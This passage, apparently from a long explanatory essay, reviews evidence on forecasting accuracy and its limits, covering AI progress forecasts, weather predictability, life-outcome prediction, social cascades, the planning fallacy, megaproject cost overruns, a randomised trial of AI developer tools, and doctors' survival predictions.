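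One-year forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on forecasts by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40 percent by the end of 2025, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. They were also fairly close on most other benchmarks, though they expected 62 percent on a cybersecurity test where models reached 82 percent. They did worse on the wider effects of AI. The leading companies' annualised revenue was $30.4 billion, nearly double the median forecast of $16 billion, and public concern grew less than the forecasters expected.

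The success of the FrontierMath forecast owes a lot to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent, far above the previous best of 2 percent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement.

Longer-range forecasts of AI progress have missed by years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey in which the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable in stature to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous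 questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he still forecast a FrontierMath score of only 32 percent for the end of 2026, and models scored 94 percent by September. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by then.

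He gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged exponential growth, failing to see that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. By the end of 2025, he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, found that experts and superforecasters also expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier.

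These misses are less independent than they look. If AI progress speeds up, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all turn out too low, so a long list of failures may come largely from one misjudged trend. Consulting more forecasters would have helped little, since most of them shared the same bias.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions that had resolved and their estimates of the major risks to humanity by 2100. Short-range records were therefore little help in deciding whose long-range estimates to trust.

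## Telling unpredictable outcomes from poor forecasting

A forecast can score badly because nobody could have foreseen the outcome, or because the forecaster missed something. Someone who says 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25 on a coin toss, and also on an easy question they could have looked up. So when economists' growth forecasts are no more accurate than an average beyond a few quarters ahead, the score alone doesn't show whether anyone could have done better.

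Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, write the two causes as a sum:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation between cases that look identical in the data. Learning error is the squared gap between the prediction and the true average for those cases. Suppose that children with identical survey answers average 3.0 on a four-point grade scale, with a variance of 0.36. A model that predicts 3.2 for all of them has an expected squared error of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and an observer sees only the 0.40. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, splits the error of probability forecasts in a similar way. A better method can reduce only the learning error, while the irreducible part shrinks only when the forecaster gets more information. (The split also matters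 for foresight rewards, since chance in the outcomes does them less harm than the overseer's own mistakes.)

### Error growth in the atmosphere

Scientists who know a system's equations can estimate the limits of its predictability without relying on anyone's forecasting record. Meteorologists, for example, run a weather model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how quickly the two runs drift apart. Both runs use the same equations, so the gap can't come from a mistake in the model.

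In 1982 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described the growth of such an error e with a simple equation, which Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2025), in *Forecast error growth*, use as a starting point for their own:

de/dt = a·e·(e∞ − e)

A small error in a weather forecast grows by a nearly constant percentage each day, then levels off at a limit, e∞. By then the forecast is no closer to the real weather than the weather of a randomly chosen day would be. Its squared error is about twice the natural variance of the weather, so predicting the average weather instead would halve the squared error.

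Under this equation, better instruments could extend forecasts without limit. Each halving of the starting error would gain one more doubling time, however small the error already was. But Lorenz had argued in 1969 that better instruments would extend weather forecasts by less than this, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to larger features. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread from features 1,000 km across to features 2,000 km across, three days from 500 km to 1,000 km, and so on, with each step taking 60 percent as long as the next larger one. Observing everything down to 1,000 km would give five days of warning, and observing everything down to 500 km would give eight. Observing ever smaller features could never extend the warning beyond 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days. Meteorologists call this limit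 the "real" butterfly effect.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week estimate of the limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 report in which errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. Later twin experiments with detailed models gave limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics, consistent with the European weather centre's estimate of 16 to 23 days.

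Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead weather can be predicted using GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and worked backwards through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020, which cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. For 61 of these cases, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5, and they stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

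The method requires knowing the outcome in advance, so these were not real forecasts. They might show that a starting state exists from which the weather a month later can be computed. But the adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's own faults as well as errors in the observations. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a second network, Pangu-Weather. At four days, Pangu-Weather's error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast, so a large part of the gain was probably specific to GraphCast.

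Using such networks to measure the limit is also a problem because they lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, made small changes to the starting states and tracked how fast the forecasts drifted apart. In physical models, the tiniest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the networks, they grew only at the same steady rate as larger ones. The researchers also trained networks to run backwards, which is practically impossible with the physical equations because tiny errors grow very rapidly when time is reversed. But a network trained on real weather recovered past conditions with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a matching network that ran forwards.

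They trace both results to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. To test this, they compared the four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter steps, small errors grew more like those in a physical model, and the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of that drop may come from repeated runs, since a network with one-hour steps must run 24 times as often as one with 24-hour steps, which gives errors more chances to compound. But the same pattern appeared in a simplified artificial atmosphere, where networks trained on every motion reproduced the rapid error growth and forecast the large-scale state about seven times worse. Newer networks that produce a range of possible forecasts have not solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026)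 covers four of them, and all had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors.

Vonich and Hakim reply that they checked their forecasts against the real atmosphere, not against another run of the network. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. That is possible, but the result with Pangu-Weather was weak, so the two-week limit is in doubt but not overturned. This approach has not settled the limit even for the atmosphere, where the physics is well understood, so it cannot give a precise limit for an economy or a software project.

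### 160 teams and one set of families

When there are no reliable equations, researchers can give many skilled people the same detailed data and see where their accuracy stops improving. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, did this with a study of American children born around 2000. In their Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. For half the families, the teams also saw six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

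*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one about the child or family when the child was nine, did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many teams. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth.

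This rules out one clumsy team or one poor algorithm as the cause. But it doesn't show that the children's lives were unpredictable, because all the teams had the same data and could have missed the same things. Sara McLanahan, who co-wrote the study, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck matters a great deal or social scientists' theories lack important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

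Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. Some of the causes were later events that nobody could have predicted from the model's data, which were last collected when the children were nine. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles attended an online school from the basement for one term and played video games instead of working. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15, and it recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

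Other causes already existed, but the surveys had missed them. A neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Another girl had chosen "not very close", the lowest available answer, to describe a relationship with her mother that included physical fights. The interviews did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have much improved the predictions.

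The main interviewers did not know the children's predicted or actual grades, so they were less tempted to look for a story that fit them. The families did know how things had turned out, though, and people can find a cause for almost anything afterwards. The interviews are good evidence that these sources of error exist, but they can't show how much each contributes.

Learning error may also explain some of the missing accuracy. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. An algorithm can't learn the true average outcome for each combination from a few thousand families. It has to rely on assumptions about which variables matter, and those assumptions may be wrong.

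*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) later extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one. The low scores in the original challenge were therefore not specific to its six outcomes. However, the models were trained on only about 2,100 families, so models trained on much larger datasets might do better.

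### How much of a tweet's success is luck

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how many times Twitter users would pass on a link, using only what was known before someone posted it. They had 852 million tweets from a single month.

| What the model knew | R² |
|---|---|
| The content, including how well the link had done before | below 0.05 |
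| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | about 0.2 |
| The above, plus the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

Past success alone predicted outcomes almost as well as all the variables together. When adding variables stops improving predictions, the remaining error may come from a variable nobody has recorded rather than from chance.

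So Martin and colleagues built an artificial network of seven million users in which nothing was hidden. Each item had a known infectiousness, meaning the average number of people that each sharer would pass it on to. They released items from 10,000 different users at 800 levels of infectiousness, and repeated every combination 1,000 times. Any difference between repeats from an identical start had to be luck. The best achievable score was therefore

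R² = 1 − (average variance between identical repeats) / (total variance)

When all items were equally infectious, at a level that reproduced the average size of real cascades, the limit was 0.93. It fell to 0.60 when infectiousness averaged 0.2 and varied between items by just 15 percent of that average. The limit fell even though a forecaster who knows each item's infectiousness has more to work with when items differ. Martin and colleagues think the reason is that more variation produces a few highly infectious items, whose cascades are both very large and very erratic.

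They then added error to the forecaster's estimate. With equally infectious items at a level of 0.3, increasing the typical error from 20 to 30 percent lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. In this network, a modest gap in the forecaster's knowledge reduced accuracy about as much as a large amount of luck did.

The simulation clearly separates missing information from randomness, but only in a simplified world. The limit depends heavily on how much real tweets vary in infectiousness, which nobody can observe directly, so the gap between 0.48 and the true limit on Twitter is unknown. The limit also applies only to predictions made before an item starts to spread. Forecasters do much better once they have seen the first few shares, just as they can predict a film's total takings much better after its opening weekend.

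### Bias, information and noise

A third approach is to look for the causes of error in the forecasts themselves. In 2021 the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a model that splits the error of probability forecasts into bias, a lack of information, and noise. In the model, everything that bears on an event adds up to a hidden total, and the event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of that total. Bias is the average gap between the reading and the total, information is how closely the two move together, and noise is variation in the reading that is unrelated to the total.

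To see why the split is useful, suppose that half of all events have an 80 percent chance of happening, the other half have a 20 percent chance, and nothing more can be known about them.

| Forecaster | Brier score, one person | Brier score, average of four such people |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct 80 or 20 percent | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Biased: always 10 points too high | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Noisy: 20 points too high or too low at random | 0.20 | 0.17 |
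| Less informed: mistakes one kind of event for the other in one case out of six, and so says 70 or 30 percent | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The noisy and the less informed forecasters have nearly the same score, but averaging forecasts within each group improves only the noisy group's score, assuming the noisy forecasters' errors are independent and the less informed all make the same mistakes. The two groups also differ in calibration. Events that noisy forecasters put at 100 percent happen only 80 percent of the time, while events that less informed forecasters put at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. With many questions and many people, the model uses such patterns to estimate each component.

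Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment tournaments. They found that superforecasters consistently owed part of their advantage to less noise, or steadier judgment, and not just to knowing more. Less noise also consistently accounted for part of the gains from training and teamwork. A later paper that Satopää co-authored, *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025), likewise lists low bias and low noise in interpreting information among the elements of foresight.

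The model doesn't measure how much information was available. Schuler and colleagues point out that useful signals generally accumulate as an event approaches, so a forecaster who seems poorly informed a year ahead may have missed nothing. But superforecasters' large lead over other people a year before questions closed suggests that some of the events were foreseeable that early. The best forecasters' accuracy sets only a minimum for what is knowable, because someone better may come along.

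### AI forecasters as a test

AI systems can raise that minimum. If a system with access to the same public information is consistently more accurate than people, some of the human error was avoidable.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing contest in which AI systems regularly answer 1,000 new questions about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the answers. In the first round, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions by the same deadline. The best AI models did about as well as the median member of the public, and superforecasters were clearly more accurate, so the machines' errors were partly avoidable. AI systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters, and wherever they are more accurate than people, the human errors are partly avoidable too.

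An AI system can read far more of the public record than a person has time to, so when it forecasts better than people, the reason may be extra reading as much as better judgment. It can also copy the odds on a prediction market, which reflect human judgment. For market questions that are still open, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its distance from the latest crowd forecast. This is a sensible temporary measure, but until the outcome is known, a system that forecasts better than the crowd loses points for differing from it.

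ForecastBench is well suited to measuring how accuracy falls with the horizon. For questions drawn from regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in a country, forecasters answer the same question for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. This avoids comparing easy distant questions with hard near ones. But the first three-year forecasts come due in 2027 and the first ten-year ones in 2034, so for now ForecastBench can show whether human errors were avoidable at fairly short horizons, though not yet at longer ones.

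## Why plans take longer and cost more than people expect

People often finish projects later than they predicted, even though they have more influence over their own work than a forecaster has over an economy. Many know that their earlier projects ran late and still believe that the current one will go to plan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this combination the planning fallacy in 1979. They argued that planners take an inside view, meaning that they reason from the steps of the plan and pay little attention to how long similar projects took.

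### Students predicting their own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked Canadian students when they would finish various tasks and then checked when they did.

| Task | Average prediction (days) | Average actual time (days) | Finished by their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Schoolwork planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
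| Other tasks planned for the coming week, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

In the first four rows, the averages leave out students who still hadn't finished when the researchers last checked, so the real delays were longer. The students believed their predictions. Those who rated their confidence were on average 70 to 84 percent sure of finishing on time, and they were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check.

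The predictions were still informative. For the theses, the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. The researchers also asked students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These worst-case dates were only about seven days too early on average, compared with 22 for the students' best estimates. But their typical error was no smaller, at about 23 days in either direction, so they were no better for telling which theses would run late.

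Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made predictions about their work. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about how the work would proceed and 3 percent about what might go wrong. Another 7 percent were about past projects, mostly ones that had gone well. This fits the inside view, but students who met their estimates were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past than those who missed them.

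An experiment with the computer exercise gave stronger evidence. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, and this made little difference to their predictions. Others also had to describe how the new exercise could end up finishing at their usual time. Their average prediction, 7.0 days, matched the average result. Yet their typical error was 1.9 days, about the same as the 1.8 days of students who had no such prompt. (Later researchers developed this idea into remedies such as reference classes and premortems.)

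The same experiment shows the effect of the horizon clearly, because all the students had the same one-hour exercise, but half had one week to finish it and half had two. The typical error was 1.1 days with the shorter deadline and 2.7 days with the longer one. Students with the longer deadline also took about twice as long to finish, so the error as a share of the actual time rose only from about 26 to 30 percent.

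Outside observers made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long the work would take. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 other students information about someone doing the exercise, including that person's own prediction. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, but the work took 6.8. Nearly half of them mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2 percent of the people doing the work, and they thought about possible obstacles much more often. But they were no more accurate, with a typical error of 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the people they were judging. That difference could be due to chance.

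### How small risks add up

A plan can be too optimistic even if every step looks safe when checked on its own. If a project has 20 independent steps and each has a 95 percent chance of going to plan, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. With 99 percent per step it would be 82 percent, and with 90 percent only 12 percent.

Real steps are rarely independent. If one programmer's illness would delay ten of them, problems will tend to occur together, and the chance that every step goes to plan is higher than 36 percent. But when the project does go wrong, several steps are likely to be affected.

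A plan with more steps is less likely to go perfectly, but its average overrun is not necessarily larger in percentage terms. Suppose each step has a 95 percent chance of taking one day and a 5 percent chance of taking four. Each step then takes 1.15 days on average, so 20 steps in sequence take an average of 23 days and 200 steps take 230. A schedule that allowed one day per step would be exceeded by 15 percent on average in both cases, although the longer project would have almost no chance of finishing on time.

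The result changes if the steps happen in parallel instead of in sequence. Suppose 20 people each do one step on the same day, and nobody can continue until all have finished. The plan allows one day, but there is a 64 percent chance that at least one person will need four, so the average is 2.9 days. With two people, the average would be 1.3 days. In this example, the relative error grows with the number of parallel steps, while in the sequence it stayed the same however long the plan became.

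People also tend to underestimate the work of coordination. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a study in which teams predicted the total working time they would need to build a Lego model. Teams of two predicted 23 minutes and used 36. Teams of four predicted 30 minutes and used 53, so they allowed for some extra coordination but not enough. Students at another university, who predicted the teams' working time without taking part, did worse. They expected the larger teams to need less working time than the smaller ones, and the larger teams used 140 percent more than these students predicted.

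Outside observers were too pessimistic about a student's computer exercise and far too optimistic about a team. An overseer who scores an agent's plan is also an outside observer, and can't assume that the score will be cautious or accurate just because someone else is doing the work.

### Whether longer tasks bring more optimism

*From Origami to Software Development*, a review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), found that underestimation was common in engineering studies but not in psychological ones, many of which used short tasks. People tended to overestimate how long short tasks would take and underestimate long ones, though part of this pattern comes from the way researchers sort the tasks.

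Suppose that half of a firm's tasks take 5 hours and half take 15, and that an estimator can tell them apart three times out of four. The best estimate for a task that looks long is 12.5 hours, since three in four such tasks take 15 hours and one in four takes 5. By the same reasoning, the best estimate for a task that looks short is 7.5 hours. These estimates are unbiased. But if a researcher groups the tasks by how long they actually took, the 15-hour tasks will have an average estimate of 11.25 hours and the 5-hour tasks an average of 8.75. The estimator will seem to underestimate long tasks and overestimate short ones.

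This is regression to the mean. Many of the tasks that took unusually long were delayed by bad luck, which nobody could have included in the estimate. The opposite pattern appears if the estimator ignores the uncertainty and says 15 hours for every task that looks long and 5 for every task that looks short. Tasks estimated at 15 hours will take 12.5 on average, and tasks estimated at 5 will take 7.5, so when tasks are sorted by estimate, long ones look overestimated and short ones underestimated. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), a blog post by a software researcher, describes this second pattern in almost all the available records of short software tasks within companies.

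Thirteen studies disagree about whether larger projects overrun more, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured size. All seven that used a project's actual time or cost found that larger projects overran more. The studies that used the estimate or the budget found little or no such effect.

Experiments avoid the problem, because the researcher sets the size of the task. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, used tasks lasting between one and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate longer ones. The effect is real, but what counts as long seems to depend on the other durations people have just experienced. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite, people reproduced short intervals by pressing a key. They made an 847-millisecond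 interval too short when it was the longest in the set and too long when it was the shortest. Pulling guesses towards the middle isn't necessarily a fault, because it can make uncertain guesses more accurate on average.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. IT professionals asked how much of a project they could complete in 20 working hours said about 20 percent, while others asked about 100 hours said 50 percent. The group given the shorter period therefore assumed they would work twice as fast, which is the reverse of the usual claim that optimism grows with length. Experiments give some support to that claim for tasks of a few minutes. Nobody can run such experiments on projects lasting months or years, so the evidence there comes from records, which have all the problems of sorting.

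### Railways, dams and Olympic Games

The best-known records of large projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor who studies how governments and companies plan them. In 2002, he and two colleagues compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. On average, rail projects cost 45 percent more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more. His team later found that new rail lines also carried about half as many passengers as forecast, while roads carried nearly 10 percent more traffic than forecast. For 245 large dams, the average cost overrun was 96 percent, and construction took 44 percent longer than planned.

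Cost overruns have been even larger at the Olympic Games. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen quote Flyvbjerg's average overruns of 252 percent for the summer games and 135 percent for the winter games, and no host had come in under its estimate. Organisers can't postpone the opening ceremony, so they often have to pay to make up for delays. Even so, Montreal didn't finish its stadium roof until 13 years after the 1976 games.

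Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued in 2002 that promoters of transport projects deliberately understated costs to get them approved, a practice often called strategic misrepresentation. They reasoned that honest mistakes could not explain the figures, because such errors should fall on both sides and shrink as planners learn. Instead, nearly nine in ten projects cost more than estimated, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years.

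Project promoters have a motive to understate time and cost, and Buehler and colleagues accept that some may do so deliberately. But one-sided errors don't prove deception, because the students in their studies also mostly underestimated how long tasks would take, despite past experience and with no funding to win.

Choosing the lowest estimate can lead to overruns even when the estimators are neither optimistic nor deceitful. Suppose a job will cost €100 million, and two firms are each equally likely, independently, to estimate €80 million or €120 million. Their estimates are right on average. But a customer who picks the lower one will get an €80 million estimate three times out of four, so the average winning estimate will be €90 million, and the job will cost about 11 percent more than that. Governments that choose between rival projects partly by their apparent cost face the same problem.

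Estimates also drift towards any number that people have just heard, an effect known as anchoring. In an experiment by Jørgensen and a colleague, software professionals estimated a median of 160 hours for a task. Others heard that the customer expected 800 hours, and estimated 300. A third group heard that the customer expected four hours, and estimated 60, even though the instructions were to ignore the customer's figure. Something similar may have happened when a Norwegian public agency announced an initial budget of €25 million for a software project. The bids came in close to that figure, the cost reached about €80 million, and the agency cancelled the project. (It later restarted the work and completed it.)

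Flyvbjerg's critics, including the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, dispute his data as well as his conclusion. He measures overruns from the estimate available when the decision to build was made. Critics object that a government may add stations or change the route before it signs contracts, so the overrun includes the cost of changes that the estimate didn't cover. Overruns measured from the contract are usually much smaller. Flyvbjerg replies that people decided to go ahead on the basis of the earlier estimate. His critics also point out that the projects were not a random sample, since he could use only those with suitable records.

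The earlier estimate seems the better starting point for judging foresight, since predicting how a plan will change is part of predicting its cost. It is harder to account for the possibility that planners deliberately published estimates they didn't believe. If they did, the overruns could make their private foresight look worse than it is.

### The developers who expected AI to save time

A randomised trial by METR avoids that difficulty because the forecasters were not trying to win approval for a project. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically taking about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then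 decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task.

On average, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a time saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

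The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent, but even a 2 percent slowdown would contradict the forecasts.

The same developers were quite good at predicting which tasks would be long. Becker and colleagues found that predicted and actual times correlated at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But the developers were wrong about whether using AI would make a task shorter. Experience may not have corrected them because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it.

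The trial is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far better than those of early 2025. METR (2026) ran a second experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new participants took an estimated 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

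Those figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement, though it thinks that by early 2026 AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier.

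Later improvements in AI tools don't make the developers' original forecasts any more accurate, since they were predicting the effect of the tools they had at the time. Developers may have predicted better in the second experiment. TFD (2026) reanalysed it in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI sped up work by 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6 percent across all tasks. If that difference is real, developers had some idea of where AI would help.

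People's impressions of how much AI helps them remain hard to check. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group surveyed, perhaps because they knew that developers' beliefs had differed from the measured results in the earlier trial.

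## Doctors' predictions of how long patients will live

Survival predictions are an unusually clean test of foresight because a date of death is much easier to check than a gain in productivity. The forecasters are trained professionals, and the horizons run from a single day to several years. The main complication is that doctors can influence the outcome. A doctor who expects a patient to die soon may decide against antibiotics, which makes an early death more likely. Glare, Virik and colleagues (2003), in *A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients*, therefore recommend that the forecaster should not be the doctor in charge of the patient's care, but in some studies that doctor made the prediction.

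### Referrals to hospices in Chicago

For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors who had just referred a patient to a hospice and asked how long the patient would live. They later obtained the dates of death, which let them check predictions by 343 doctors for 468 patients. The doctors gave their estimates to researchers, not patients, so they had no need to soften them.

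Half the patients in Christakis and Lamont's study died within 24 days. They counted a prediction as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted, so a prediction of 30 days was accurate if the patient died between about day 20 and day 40. By this standard, 20 percent of predictions were accurate, 63 percent were too optimistic and 17 percent were too pessimistic. If predictions between half and twice the actual survival are counted as accurate, the share rises to 34 percent.

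On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. Quick deaths raise this average greatly, since a patient who was predicted to live 60 days but dies after two contributes a ratio of 30. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) gives the median prediction as 77 days, which is about three times the median survival.

Whether the error grew with the horizon depends on how one sorts the patients:

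| Length of survival | Average ratio of predicted to actual survival, sorted by prediction | The same ratio, sorted by actual survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 days | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| 31–90 days | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 91–180 days | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| More than 180 days | 18.7 | 0.7 |

Regression to the mean causes much of this contrast, as it does when researchers sort tasks by how long they took. The patients who died very quickly include many who declined unexpectedly, and those who lived longest include many who did unexpectedly well. A family knows only the prediction, so the middle column is more useful to them. The longer the predicted survival, the less families could rely on the prediction.

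Doctors who had known the patient longer were less accurate. Each extra year of acquaintance raised the odds of an overly pessimistic prediction, compared with an accurate one, by 12 percent. Christakis and Lamont suggest that doctors with less contact may be less personally invested in the outcome, and an oncologist wrote in a commentary published with the study that attachment makes doctors reluctant to admit that death is near. This explanation fits the figures poorly, because attachment should have made doctors too optimistic. The most experienced quarter of the doctors made fewer errors in both directions, but White and colleagues found that other studies did not consistently confirm the benefit of experience.

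### Good ranking and poor dates

Suppose three patients will live for 10, 30 and 100 days, and a doctor predicts 20, 60 and 200. All three predictions are too optimistic by Christakis and Lamont's standard, but they rank the patients correctly. A hospice with one free bed could use the predictions to choose the patient who needs it soonest.

Doctors rank patients by how long they will live moderately well, even though most of their predictions for individual patients are inaccurate. Glare and colleagues pooled 1,563 predictions for cancer patients from eight studies, including the one in Chicago. Only 25 percent were correct to within a week, and 27 percent were too long by at least four weeks. Yet the rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.60, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*,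 a later review, describes a Japanese study of 2,036 patients with a clearer contrast. Only 35 percent of its predictions were within about a third of the actual survival, but the rank correlation was 0.69.

Shortening all of doctors' predictions by the same proportion reduces the bias but leaves most of the scatter, as students' worst-case dates for their theses do. Patients in Glare and colleagues' data typically lived about 30 percent less time than predicted, but the researchers advise against just multiplying predictions by 0.7. The psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes once calculated that halving a set of predictions would have made them only marginally more accurate, according to *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer*.

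The bias also varies by setting. *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* covers 200 patients with a median survival of 7.6 months, far longer than in the hospice studies. Their oncologists underestimated survival in 44 percent of cases and overestimated it in 23 percent. A correction based on hospice patients would have made these predictions worse.

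Doctors can also give a realistic range. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists to estimate, for each of 102 patients with incurable cancer, how long 90, 50 and 10 percent of similar patients would live. These answers served as the patient's worst-case, expected and best-case estimates. They were well calibrated, and 10 percent of the patients died before their worst-case date, as intended. These oncologists seem to have understood the limits of their foresight much better than the finance executives whose ranges for stock returns were far too narrow.

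### Days, weeks, months and years

The largest comparison across horizons used records from a London system for people nearing the end of life. In *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, Orlovic, Droney and colleagues (2023) examined 98,187 patients for whom a clinician had chosen a prognosis of "days", "weeks", "months" or "a year or more". They took these to mean under 14 days, 14 to 59 days, 60 to 364 days, and 365 days or more.

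| Prediction | Predictions that were correct | Share of all patients who lived this long | Share of those patients whom clinicians identified | Median survival after this prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 74% | 10% | 25% | 4 days |
| Weeks | 32% | 13% | 32% | 24 days |
| Months | 32% | 19% | 48% | 146 days |
| A year or more | 83% | 59% | 79% | 639 days |

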